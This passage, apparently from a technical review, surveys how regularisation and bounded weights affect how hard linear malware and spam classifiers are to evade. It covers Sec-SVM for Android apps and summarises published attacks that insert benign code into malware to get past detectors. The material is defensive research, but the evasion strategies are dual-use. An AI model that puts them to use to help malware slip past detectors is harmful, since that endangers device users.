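
Evenness, E, runs from 1/d, when one feature has all the weight, to 1, when all the weights have the same absolute value. For (2, 0, 0, 0), S is 75% and E is 25%; for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), S is 0 and E is 100%. The trained classifiers came out as follows:

| Penalty | PDF malware: S | PDF malware: E | Spam: S | Spam: E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
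| L2 | 0% | 47% | 0% | 37% |
| L∞ | 0% | 100% | 4% | 96% |
| L1 | 91% | 2% | 86% | 4% |
| Elastic net | 55% | 13% | 67% | 6% |
| Octagonal | 69% | 29% | 12% | 88% |

On both spam and PDF malware, the L∞ SVM's performance degraded most slowly as the attacker changed more features. Russu measured performance by the area under the detection curve, counting only false-alarm rates up to 10%. The digits were also used to test dense attacks. In one example, only the L∞ and octagonal SVMs still recognised a 9 after a sparse attack, and only the L2 and elastic-net SVMs did after a dense L2 attack. That is only one image, but a separate comparison of the L2 and L∞ SVMs over all the malicious test digits gave the same ranking, with the L∞ SVM detecting far more of them under sparse attack and the L2 SVM doing better under dense attack.

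The L∞ SVM gave up sparsity for security. It used every PDF feature, while the L1 SVM used 9% of them and the octagonal SVM used 31%. Sparsity (S) limits how even the weights can be (E). Only a share 1 − S of the weights is non-zero, and none exceeds the largest, so E can be at most 1 − S. The octagonal SVM almost reached this limit on both tasks, which means that nearly all its non-zero weights had the same size. On PDF malware, the elastic net had an S of 55% and an E of 13%, well below its limit of 45%.

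A classifier's position along that limit depends on the defender's priorities. Russu chose each classifier's settings by maximising its accuracy on unaltered data, measured by the area under the full curve, plus αE + βS. Both multipliers were 0.1 for PDF malware, but α was set to 0.2 for spam to favour security. This probably helps explain why the octagonal spam filter kept 88% of its weights and the PDF detector only 31%. The octagonal results are therefore examples of a trade-off, and a defender with less memory could choose a sparser filter and accept more evasion.

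### When evenness misleads

The octagonal SVM withstood the attack on PDF malware better than the L2 SVM, although its weights were less even. Russu attributes this to the attacker being able only to increase feature values, whereas E allows for changes in both directions. Such an attacker can lower the score only through features with negative weights, which are typical of harmless files. Weights of (3, 0, 0, −0.2) have an evenness of only 27%, but each addition lowers the score by at most 0.2, compared with up to 1 for the perfectly even weights (1, 1, 1, −1). A defender facing this attacker therefore needs to limit the negative weights. An L∞ penalty treats both signs alike, but a defender can set separate limits by bounding each weight individually, as in Sec-SVM, a classifier for Android malware.

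Evenness of the weights also does not reflect which features an input contains. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) studied linear and nonlinear classifiers on two collections of Android apps. It compared their robustness to sparse attacks with the evenness of explanations, which divide a classifier's score among the features. Evenness of the plain gradient, which for a linear classifier is the weight vector, was not a reliable guide to robustness. Evenness was more closely related to robustness when the explanation multiplied the gradient by the input, so that absent features contributed nothing, or used integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path to the input. Designers can use the evenness of these explanations to choose between models without simulating attacks, but the measure applies only to sparse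 attacks on features that are either present or absent.

### Replacing one feature with another

Spammers rarely need to delete a suspicious word outright, because they can misspell it or use a synonym. Li and Vorobeychik argue in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014) that this makes sparse models especially easy to evade. Suppose "money" and "cash" are equally typical of spam, and training puts a weight of 2 on "money" and drops "cash" as redundant. Replacing "money" with "cash" then lowers the spam score by 2 without changing the message's meaning. If both words had a weight of 1, the swap would leave the score unchanged. An ordinary L1 distance counts the swap as two changes, a deletion and an addition, and so overstates the spammer's effort. Li and Vorobeychik instead group interchangeable features and measure the attacker's effort by the easiest substitute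 in each group.

The experiments used two email collections and a set of internet advertisements, and tested naive Bayes, linear and Gaussian-kernel SVMs, and neural networks. Those on the Enron emails varied the number of features from 5 to 1,000 and simulated an attacker with a limited number of queries. The number of features that gave the lowest error without an attack was typically too small once the attacker responded. When much of the traffic was malicious, evasion could account for most of the test error, and substitution could increase the error further.

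A simple remedy is to merge each group into a single feature, such as "contains any word from this group". This often worked very well on the Enron emails but relatively poorly on the Ling-spam collection. Li and Vorobeychik's main proposal is to train a linear classifier against simulated attackers while keeping an L1 penalty. This classifier had lower error than the standard SVM and earlier game-theoretic methods in all their tests. When they allowed the attacker more queries, the trained classifier used more features, even though the penalty still favoured using few. Removing features can reduce overfitting but make evasion easier, so a defender who prunes them only to improve clean accuracy is likely to prune too many.

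*Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (2018) contradicts the dual-norm rule. It models the classifier and attacker as players in a game and concludes that L1 penalties defend best against sparse attacks. An L1 penalty might well help if it happened to remove the features that are easiest to change. But an attacker who knows the weights will target the features that remain, and in Russu's digit example the sparse attack did fool the L1 SVM. The L∞ penalty has stronger support against a perfect-knowledge attacker with an L1 budget.

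### Choosing a kernel

Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, extended the matching rule to nonlinear SVMs and found the choice of kernel crucial. They recommend the Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₁), against sparse attacks and the Gaussian kernel, which uses the squared L2 distance, against dense ones. The aim is to keep an altered malicious sample similar to the original, as measured by the kernel. Changing one feature by 3 gives a distance of 3 in the Laplacian kernel and 9 in the Gaussian. Changing 100 features by 0.1 each gives distances of 10 and 1 respectively. If the features can only be 0 or 1, as in the spam data, the two distances are equal and the choice makes no difference.

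Russu's thesis supports the recommendation with an upper limit on how far the score can fall, but the derivation has gaps. It assumes that the attack sample's similarity to each training sample drops by no more than a certain factor. This limits how far the score can fall as the attack sample moves away from malicious training samples, but an attacker can also lower the score by moving towards legitimate ones. For the Gaussian kernel, the derivation also applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which do not obey it. The argument is best treated as a guide to which kernels to try.

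Far from all the training data, the values of both kernels also vanish, so the score approaches the constant b. If b is positive, a sample unlike anything in the training set is classified as malicious, and the attacker has to imitate legitimate data. To strengthen this effect, Russu suggests either lowering the penalty for errors on malicious training samples, which limits how much those samples contribute to the score, or reducing γ. In tests on PDF malware with 5,000 training and 5,000 test files, changing the error penalties worked better than using a separate γ for each class, and both improved on the plain Laplacian SVM. These tests did not include a Gaussian SVM, so they support the adjustments more than the choice of kernel. The advice on γ is also hard to generalise, since Yadav and colleagues found that image classifiers became more robust with a shorter kernel length scale, which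 means a larger γ.

### The best penalty when data are scarce

Adversarial training already puts the dual norm inside the loss, but a penalty outside the loss can still work better if it matches the attack. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) studied linear classifiers on Gaussian data with labels from a noisy linear rule. They let the number of examples n and the number of features d grow in a fixed ratio and derived the exact error in the limit. Under L∞ attack, an L1 penalty, which uses the dual norm, gave lower robust error than L2 when n/d was low and the attack budget was large, even with the best λ for each penalty. The advantage came from the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right until someone attacks them. As n/d approached zero, this error vanished for the L1 penalty but not for the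 L2 or L3 penalties.

The rule does not hold at every budget. With as many examples as features, they varied the order r of the penalty λΣ|wᵢ|ʳ and found that the best value moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the L∞ budget grew. For moderate budgets, a penalty between L1 and L2 was best. Their limit on the gap between robust error in training and on new data suggests why. One part depends on how well the penalty suits the data, whatever the attack, and another is proportional to

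(ε/√n) × the largest dual norm that the penalty allows

Matching the penalty to the attack reduces only the part of the error that grows with ε. When ε is small, it is better to choose the penalty that suits the data, which is L2 for these Gaussian data. Other data may favour L1 for reasons unrelated to any attacker. For example, Stefansson and colleagues prove that, for regression with an L∞ distance, the prediction error falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n if few of the true weights are non-zero and the inputs meet certain conditions.

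The theory also covers attackers who find some features harder to change than others. If a change δ takes effort √(δᵀΣδ), where the matrix Σ sets the difficulty of each direction, the dual norm is √(wᵀΣ⁻¹w), which penalises weight most heavily in the directions that are easiest to change. In the simulations, this matched penalty gave the lowest robust error, and its advantage grew with the budget. Similarly, if a sparse attacker needs effort aᵢ for each unit of change to feature i, the penalty is the largest value of |wᵢ|/aᵢ. A word that a spammer cannot do without may therefore safely have a larger weight than one with many synonyms.

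All these results count any change within the budget as an attack, including one that makes a spam message harmless. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, consider only changes that leave the true score w⋆·x as it was. For a linear classifier with no bias, such an attack can succeed only if

ε × min over ν of ‖w − νw⋆‖* ≥ |w·x|

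The minimum that replaces the full dual norm ‖w‖* is never larger than it, so penalising the dual norm still lowers an upper limit on the damage. This supports the rule, but making w an exact multiple of w⋆ would be another defence, because the minimum would then be zero and no such attack would exist at any budget.

Word substitution is an attack of this kind. Suppose all four features are equally good evidence of spam, so that w⋆ is proportional to (1, 1, 1, 1). Removing the first feature and adding the second leaves the true score unchanged but takes 2 off the score of the concentrated classifier, which has weights (2, 0, 0, 0), while the even classifier is immune. If only the first feature is evidence of spam, the concentrated classifier is immune, and an attacker can fool the even one by changing the three irrelevant features.

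## Bounded weights in Android malware detection

Drebin, a malware detector for Android phones, uses a linear classifier, so limiting its weights should make it harder to evade. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) tested this with Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin with upper and lower bounds on every weight. An attacker who knew the weights needed about seven times as many changes to evade Sec-SVM as to evade Drebin. But these attacks altered only lists of features, and researchers who later worked with real apps evaded Sec-SVM almost every time.

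### The features Drebin uses

An Android app is an archive containing a manifest and compiled code. The manifest lists the app's components, the hardware it uses and the permissions it requests, such as permission to send text messages. Drebin reads both without running the app, which is quick enough to do on the phone. It collects eight kinds of text string. Four come from the manifest: hardware, requested permissions, component names, and the events that components respond to. The other four come from the code: calls to restricted system functions, calls that malware often makes, the permissions the code uses, and network addresses. Each string is a feature, with the value 1 if the app contains it and 0 if not. A linear SVM with the usual L2 penalty gives each feature a weight, and Drebin reports an app as malware if its score is zero or more.

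Adding a feature is usually safe for the attacker. An app works as before if the attacker adds a request for a permission it never uses, or puts a web address in a function that never runs. Removing a feature is harder. Without a permission, the malware may no longer work as intended, and hiding a system call risks a mistake that makes Android shut the app down. Demontis and colleagues therefore simulated two attackers. One could only add features, while the other could also remove features extracted from the code, but not those from the manifest.

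### From sensitivity to bounds

Demontis and colleagues define a classifier's sensitivity as the drop in score per changed feature. If the attacker changes K features, the score falls by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights, so

(g(x) − g(x′)) / K ≤ average of the K largest |wᵢ| ≤ ‖w‖∞

Limiting the largest weight limits the sensitivity for every K. Suppose a malicious app has a score of 3. If no weight exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, the attacker needs at least seven changes, because six would only bring the score to zero, which still counts as malware. If the largest weight is 2.5, two changes may be enough.

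Rescaling the weights and the bias together changes the sensitivity but none of the classifier's decisions, so Demontis and colleagues assume in this argument that the absolute weights add up to 1. The sensitivity is then at most 1, when a single feature has all the weight, and at least 1/d, when all d features have equal weight.

An L∞ penalty, which suits attackers who change few features, would be one way to limit the largest weight. Sec-SVM uses bounds instead:

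minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ·g(xᵢ))

subject to lower boundₖ ≤ wₖ ≤ upper boundₖ for every feature k

The objective is the same as for the ordinary SVM, and the problem remains convex. If all the bounds are ±u, an L∞ penalty with a suitable multiplier has the same effect. But the bounds can also differ between features, and between positive and negative weights.

Training needs only one extra step. Each round works as follows:

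1. Take a small random batch of apps and find those with a correct-side score below 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective from these apps and the L2 penalty, and move the weights a short distance against it.
3. Clip the weights. Any weight above its upper bound goes back to that bound, and any weight below its lower bound goes up to it.
4. Adjust the bias b, which has no bounds.

The rounds continue until the objective hardly changes. Suppose the upper bound is 0.5 and the permission to send text messages has a weight of 0.48. If the batch contains malicious apps that request this permission and still score too low, the gradient step might raise the weight to 0.56, and clipping then returns it to 0.5. The apps still score too low, so later steps keep raising the weights of their other features. The bounds thus spread the evidence over many features. The drawback, as with an L∞ penalty,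 is that the model is dense.

### Tuning the bounds with simulated attacks

Cross-validation on unaltered apps would favour loose bounds, because the plain SVM detects slightly more unaltered malware than Sec-SVM. Demontis and colleagues instead chose the bounds that maximised

detection rate without attack + λ × average detection rate under attack

To compute the second term, they attacked the malicious apps in each validation set with 1 change, then 2, and so on up to a maximum, and averaged the detection rates. The simulated attacker had perfect knowledge and could both add and remove features. Simulating this attack on a linear classifier takes little computation. The attacker goes through the weights from the largest absolute value down, removing features with positive weights where possible and adding missing features with negative weights.

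They used five-fold cross-validation to try upper bounds of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with lower bounds of −0.1, −0.5 and −1. They set λ, the weight given to detection under attack, to 0.01 to avoid losing much accuracy on unaltered apps. Suppose one setting detects 96.0% of malware without attack and 20% on average under attack, while another detects 95.6% and 70%. Adding 0.01 times the second rate to the first gives totals of 0.962 and 0.963, so the second setting is chosen. Because the attack term can add at most 0.01, this procedure never selects a setting that lowers ordinary detection on the validation data by more than one percentage point, however much security it would gain. A defender who expects determined attackers could reasonably choose a larger λ.

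The same procedure works for any penalty, including an ordinary λ‖w‖₂², as long as the defender can simulate a relevant attack, but the quality of the result is limited by the accuracy of the simulation. Sec-SVM's tuning assumed that changing each feature takes the attacker separate effort, and this assumption turned out to be its main weakness.

### Fifteen changes instead of two

The main data set contained 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious apps. Demontis and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least five antivirus scanners flagged it and as benign if none did. From over a million different features, they kept the 10,000 whose frequency differed most between the two classes. In each of ten runs, they drew 60,000 apps at random, gave half to the defender for training and half to attackers who had to build their own copy of the classifier, and tested on the apps not drawn. They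 set the threshold so that 1% of benign apps caused a false alarm.

Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the plain SVM. An average of 50 SVMs, each trained on random subsets of the apps and features, detected the most, at over 96%. But an attacker with perfect knowledge could reduce the plain SVM's detection rate to 60% by changing two features per app, and needed fifteen changes to reduce Sec-SVM's to the same level. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, but the ratio of the two figures is 7.5.

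The largest absolute weight was about 2.5 in the plain SVM, 1 in the averaged classifier and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so it was about five times as large in the plain SVM as in Sec-SVM. The number of changes needed to evade detection also depends on the smaller weights, on which features an app contains and on how far its score is above the threshold.

The bounds also changed which attacks worked best. Against the plain SVM, the attacker mostly added rare features with large negative weights, such as a permission to use stored login details, which only 0.05% of the malicious apps requested. Tuning had given Sec-SVM a tighter bound on negative weights than on positive ones, so the attacker gained more by removing features. The attacker often removed a call that looks up the phone's network operator, which appeared in 46% of malicious apps. Removing features is more likely to break an app than adding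 them, so evading Sec-SVM may be harder than the number of changes suggests.

Sec-SVM did not protect against mimicry attacks that changed many features. In these attacks, the attacker makes malware resemble benign apps without knowing the classifier. The attacker estimates how common each feature is in malicious and in benign apps, then adds or removes features, starting with those whose frequencies differ most. With few changes, this worked less well than an attack based on the classifier's weights. But after many changes, the feature vectors of malicious and benign apps became almost indistinguishable, so no classifier using those features could reliably separate them. Demontis and colleagues attribute this weakness to the choice of features and recommend using ones that are harder to manipulate.

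They also trained a Sec-SVM on only the manifest features, which their attacker could not remove. It detected significantly less malware even without an attack, so discarding the features that are easiest to remove was not a good solution.

### Attacks on real apps

A simulated attack that changes fifteen entries in a list of features does not produce an app. There may be no working program with exactly those features, in which case the simulation exaggerates the threat. Or a single edit to an app may change dozens of features at once, in which case counting features exaggerates the attacker's effort. Demontis and colleagues had argued that it would be difficult to change many features without damaging the malware, and the value of Sec-SVM depends on this.

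In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) tested a plain SVM and Sec-SVM by inserting code from benign apps into malicious ones. Their data set had about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. For each classifier, they altered only malware that it had detected, and every altered app that their software managed to build evaded detection. This was also true when they required a score well inside the benign range instead of just below zero.

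Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features. But each piece of inserted code contained many features, and the altered apps had similar size and complexity whichever classifier they were meant to evade. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features "overestimates" the protection Sec-SVM gives.

Their success rate leaves out apps that the software failed to build. These made up 10.5% of attempts against the plain SVM and 19.6% against Sec-SVM, rising to 15% and 26.7% when the attack aimed for a clearly benign score. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool, which a determined attacker could fix, so the higher failure rate against Sec-SVM may not reflect any remaining protection.

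Their Sec-SVM also differed from the original. They set one limit on the absolute value of all weights and lowered it until the weights were distributed much as in the 2017 experiment, without tuning it against simulated attacks. Their attacker could only add features, so the defence needs a tight bound on negative weights. With a lower bound of zero, adding features could never reduce the score. Other researchers had built classifiers with this property for Windows malware. Pierazzi and colleagues report that these classifiers produced many false alarms and detected 13% less malware on average. An attacker could still evade such a classifier by hiding features the malware already has.

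### Re-tests in 2026

*DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include several of Sec-SVM's designers, found that the attack on real apps had been less practical than it seemed. The original software produced four installable apps in 100 attempts against Drebin and none against Sec-SVM, and all four crashed when run. Pierazzi and colleagues had checked that their apps installed and started on an emulator, so differences between software versions may explain some of these failures. After Scano and colleagues repaired the software, it evaded both classifiers every time. They ran 50 of the resulting apps on a phone, and all of them started, but only 32 made the same system calls as before they were modified (the text of the paper gives 38).

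They also built a more precise attack that adds or hides one component of an app at a time. It was just as successful, and 46 of 50 apps kept their original behaviour. The average number of features changed was:

| Attack | Drebin | Sec-SVM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature vectors only | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Real apps, one component at a time | 1.0 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Real apps, inserting whole pieces of benign code | 20.7 | 26.6 | 1.3 |

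Sec-SVM therefore keeps its relative advantage on real apps if the attacker makes small, separate changes. But software can easily make six changes automatically, and the altered apps were on average only 0.17% larger than the originals. The advantage disappeared when the attacker knew nothing about the classifier but could make up to 300 changes and submit 40 versions of each app. On one data set, the attack succeeded for 94% of apps against Drebin and 96% against Sec-SVM. On another, it succeeded for 96% and 95% respectively.

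Bounded weights can still slow a less capable attacker. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of choosing which pieces of benign code to insert, using apps from 2021 to 2024. They calculated each piece's effect on the features and allowed 20 submissions per app. The attackers saw only the verdicts, but could practise on a classifier of the same type trained on other data. To keep the comparison fair, the test used only malware that all seven detectors had caught before the attack.

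| How the attacker chose the code | Evasion of plain SVM | Evasion of Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy learned by trial and error (REPLICANT) | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Largest effect on the practice classifier's score, as in Pierazzi and colleagues | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Random pieces, kept if they lowered that score (EvadeDroid) | 84.0% | 73.5% |
| Tree search guided by that score (AdvDroidZero) | 73.5% | 53.6% |
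| At random | 74.2% | 54.3% |

Sec-SVM stopped about 20 percentage points more of the random attacks, but made almost no difference to the two strongest attacks. Random attacks rarely change the few features with very large weights, but they do so often enough to matter when those weights have no limit. A stronger attacker gets past the bounds by finding enough features to change.

Other defences have the same problem when the number of changes is unlimited. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) evaded one adversarially trained Android detector with 99.45% of their altered feature vectors and another with 96.62%.

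### The cost without an attack

The small loss of detection in the 2017 experiment has not been typical of later versions. The share of unaltered malware that each classifier detected was:

| Test | Plain SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Pierazzi and colleagues, 10,000 features | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| Scano and colleagues, apps from 2014 to 2018, 10,000 features | 87.7% | 78.7% |
| Scano and colleagues, same apps, all features | 84.9% | 82.7% |
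| Scano and colleagues, apps from 2017 to 2022, all features | 77.3% | 75.4% |

In the first test, Sec-SVM missed 1,844 of 5,952 malicious apps before any attack, nearly three times as many as the plain SVM. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute this partly to the bounds and partly to training that did not fully converge. The figures also depend on the threshold, which they did not set to give both classifiers the same false-alarm rate. Even so, the results of Scano and colleagues suggest that bounded weights harm detection less when the classifier can spread the evidence over more features.

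McFadden and colleagues also combined Sec-SVM with 15 rounds of adversarial training, then tested it against attackers with perfect knowledge. The last column below shows F1 on unaltered apps in the first month after training. F1 combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Classifier | Attack used in training | Evasion by REPLICANT | F1 without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
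| Plain SVM | Greedy | 99.9% | 80.7 |
| Sec-SVM | Greedy | 48.4% | 68.3 |
| Plain SVM | REPLICANT | 9.8% | 73.7 |
| Sec-SVM | REPLICANT | 8.9% | 60.8 |

Before adversarial training, F1 was 81.7 for the plain SVM and 78.7 for Sec-SVM. Training on the greedy attack, which reuses the same few pieces of code, did not help the plain SVM, but combined with bounded weights it halved the evasion rate. When training used the more varied attacks from REPLICANT, adding the bounds barely changed the evasion rate and lowered F1 by 13 points. A defender who can generate varied attacks for training therefore has little reason to bound the weights as well.

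That protection depends on knowing what the attacker can insert. When McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors with only half of the available code pieces and then gave the attacker all of them, REPLICANT's average success rate across the seven detectors rose from 8.7% to 91.3%.

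## What weight decay does to the decision boundary

Weight decay can make a linear classifier harder to evade only by changing the direction of its weights, because shrinking the weights and bias by the same factor leaves the decision boundary where it was. It changes the direction indirectly, by making inputs that the classifier already gets right count for more in training. The effect can be large in linear classifiers and also appears in small neural networks. In the larger image networks that researchers have tested recently, weight decay alone has given little or no protection.

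### How the norm of the weights scales the loss

The score of a linear classifier is the norm of its weights multiplied by the input's distance from the boundary:

g(x) = ‖w‖₂ · d(x)

where d(x) is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, and Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, use this to explain what the penalty does. The hinge loss of a training point is

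max(0, 1 − ‖w‖₂ · y·d(x))

so it is zero for any point more than 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary on the correct side. A large norm makes this distance short, and only points that are misclassified or very close to the boundary affect training. A small norm makes it long, and points far from the boundary count too.

The four training points used earlier show the difference. Dividing w = (3, 4) and b = −5 by ten leaves the boundary where it was, but the distance at which the loss reaches zero grows from 0.2 to 2:

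| Training point | Label | Distance on the correct side | Hinge loss, ‖w‖₂ = 5 | Hinge loss, ‖w‖₂ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | + | 1.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| (1, 1) | + | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| (2, 1) | − | −1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| (0, 0) | − | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the larger norm, only the misclassified point (2, 1) has loss, so it alone determines where training moves the boundary next. With the smaller norm, all four points have loss, and moving the boundary away from any of them lowers the total loss equally fast.

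If the penalty is strong enough to keep every point in this position, the average loss is 1 − ‖w‖₂ × (the average of y·d(x)). For a given norm, training then maximises the average distance on the correct side, which Tanay and Griffin call the adversarial distance. The logistic loss behaves the same way when the norm is small. When the norm is very large, both losses are close to zero for correctly classified points and rise in proportion to the distance for misclassified ones, so training concentrates on errors.

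The adversarial distance has a simple geometric form. Let i and j be the mean inputs of the negative and positive classes, and suppose the classes are the same size. Averaging the distances over each class leaves only the means, and the bias cancels:

adversarial distance = ½ ‖j − i‖₂ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between w and the line joining the two means. The average distance is greatest at θ = 0, the direction used by the nearest centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. In the four-point example, the means are (1, 0.5) and (2, 1). The weights (3, 4) are at 27° to that line, and the average distance is 0.50. Turning the weights to (2, 1) raises it to 0.56.

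This average is only a rough guide to security. It can be large even when some inputs are very close to the boundary, and because the bias cancels out, it does not determine where the boundary lies between the classes. Tanay and Griffin found that very strongly regularised SVMs had badly placed boundaries for this reason, with very high error on both training and test data.

### Tilting along directions of low variance

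With a weak penalty, the boundary can tilt far from the nearest centroid direction without losing accuracy. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* illustrates this with a two-dimensional example in which a single noisy training point tilts the boundary. Suppose a similar training set has 100 positive images at (1, 0), 100 negative images at (−1, 0), and one noisy positive image at (−1, 0.1). The first feature perfectly separates the ordinary images, but only the second, which hardly varies, distinguishes the noisy image from the negative ones.

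To classify the noisy image correctly, an SVM has to turn a difference of 0.1 into a large difference in score, which takes a large weight on the second feature. Minimising the total hinge loss plus λ‖w‖₂² gives a bias of zero and these weights:

| λ | Weights | Angle from the first feature | Distance of ordinary images from the boundary | Noisy image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | (1, 20) | 87° | 0.05 | Correct |
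| 0.01 | (1, 5) | 79° | 0.20 | Wrong |
| 0.05 | (1, 1) | 45° | 0.71 | Wrong |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.1) | 6° | 1.00 | Wrong |

All four classifiers label every ordinary image correctly, so a test on ordinary images would not distinguish them. But an attacker needs a change twenty times as large to evade the last classifier as to evade the first. To label one more training image correctly, the first classifier places its decision boundary 95% closer to the ordinary images than the last one does.

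Tanay and Griffin looked for this pattern in MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset. For each pair of digits, they trained 81 linear SVMs with λ ranging from 0.1 to 10 million, using 3,000 images of each digit. Training error was lowest at small λ, test error was lowest at intermediate λ, and adversarial distance was greatest at large λ. As λ fell, the boundary tilted towards directions in which the images varied little, and eventually it moved very close to the data to accommodate a few misclassified images. The tilting was much stronger for sevens and nines, which are hard to separate, than for zeros and ones.

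Here too, choosing λ by test error gives a weaker penalty than robustness requires. But if the usual setting is so weak that the classifier overfits, a stronger penalty can improve both accuracy and robustness.

### Whether high dimension is to blame

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the way an L∞ attacker's effect on a linear score grows with the number of features. The tilting account began as a challenge to this explanation. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object that the score also grows with the number of features if the weights and pixels keep the same distributions. The ratio of the attacker's effect to the score, which determines whether an attack succeeds, therefore need not change.

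In one experiment, researchers enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 by interpolation, added some noise to both versions, and trained a linear SVM on each. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test images took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This increase is about what one would expect if each pixel changes by the same amount, because the L2 norm of such a change grows with the side length of the image. The attack was therefore no less visible on the large images, even though they had about fifty times as many pixels.

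Another test used images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half was random noise in both classes, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The SVM gave weights near zero to the left half and nearly equal weights to the right. An attacker had to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would also see that image as halfway between the classes. This classifier has no adversarial examples in the usual sense, even though it is linear and has 10,000 features.

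These tests show that high dimension and linearity are not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. They do not show that dimension is harmless, because interpolated pixels mostly repeat existing information. If extra features carry little information about the class but training still gives them weight, the attacker's influence on the score grows faster than the score. This is also how a boundary tilts, and more features of this kind give it more directions to tilt in. The two explanations are therefore closer than the dispute suggests, and both imply that a classifier should not depend on features that barely separate the classes.

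### The dispute over 3s and 7s

Goodfellow and colleagues had judged weight decay a poor substitute for adversarial training after an L1 penalty failed to help a neural network. They reported no test of it on their logistic regression model for telling 3s from 7s. Galloway and colleagues ran that test:

| Logistic regression trained with | Error on unaltered digits | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
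| No stated defence (Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| L2 decay, λ = 0.05, starting from the class means | 4% | 59% |
| L2 decay, λ = 3.25, from a random start | about 4% | 64% |
| L1 decay, λ = 3.25, from a random start | about 4% | 43% |
| L1 decay, λ = 32 | not stated | 25% |
| FGSM adversarial training, ε = 0.25 | about 4% | about 29% |

The 59% figure they emphasise owes much to the starting point. They set the initial weights to the average 3 minus the average 7, which is the nearest centroid direction. That choice alone reduced the error under attack to about 60%, with an error of about 5.2% on unaltered digits. Further training with a light penalty improved the error on unaltered digits and kept the robustness. The results from random starting weights are better evidence for weight decay, because training reached a robust direction without starting near one, although this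 required a λ 65 times as large.

L1 decay did better than L2 at the same λ, as the dual-norm rule predicts for an L∞ attack. Adversarial training did better still, at about the same clean error. Only the very strong L1 penalty had a lower error under attack, but without its clean error we can't tell how much accuracy it lost on clean inputs. For the attack Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind, these results support their preference for adversarial training but not their dismissal of weight decay, which prevented between a third and more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

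Galloway and colleagues nevertheless prefer L2 decay, because the adversarially trained model was fragile in another way. Most of its weights were close to zero and a few were large. Setting about 20 of the 784 pixels to full brightness, at the positions of its most extreme weights, reduced its accuracy to no better than chance. The undefended model withstood this attack but not FGSM, and the L2 model was reasonably robust to both. The comparison somewhat favours L2, because they chose the pixels using the weights of sparse models, including one trained with strong L1 decay, not those of the L2 model. But the direction of the result is unsurprising, since concentrated weights make a model vulnerable to attacks that change only a few pixels.

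The two groups also disagree about whether people can read digits altered by 0.25 per pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues say people can read them easily, while Galloway and colleagues call their own altered digits ambiguous even to people. Both may be right, because the alterations differ. The attack on the original model adds a pattern that looks like noise. The most damaging direction for the L2 model is close to the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, so the attacker has to draw a faint version of the other digit. Some of the remaining 59% error may therefore come from images whose correct label is no longer clear, in which case the figure understates how well the defence works.

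### When adversarial training shifts the data too far

The same experiment tested whether the penalty from adversarial training fades as the model becomes more accurate. In terms of distance, training against an L2 attacker replaces ‖w‖₂ · y·d(x) with

‖w‖₂ · (y·d(x) − ε)

Every point moves a distance ε towards the wrong side of the decision boundary, and the penalty can shrink only if ε is small compared with the points' distances from the boundary.

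With ε = 0.25, Galloway and colleagues saw the penalty persist for much of the training. The weights shrank while the training loss rose, and by the time the loss began to flatten, few weights were far from zero. Training always ended at the same sparse solution, whatever the starting weights, with or without L2 decay. This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' warning that the penalty might not fade in a model that underfits.

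With ε = 0.5, training failed altogether. This is unavoidable for an L∞ attacker when pixels run from 0 to 1 and the classes are the same size. The average correct-side score before the attack is ½ w·(j − i), where i and j are the class means, and the attack subtracts 0.5‖w‖₁ from it. The means differ by at most 1 at any pixel, so the average after the attack is at most zero. No weights can then give a lower logistic loss than all zeros, which assign every image a probability of one half.

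Weight decay has no such threshold. Too strong a penalty also causes underfitting, but gradually, and Galloway and colleagues consider this stability weight decay's main advantage. Their preference for it is reasonable when the defender does not know the attacker's budget, but the argument is weaker when the budget is known and well below the distance between the classes.

### From linear classifiers to neural networks

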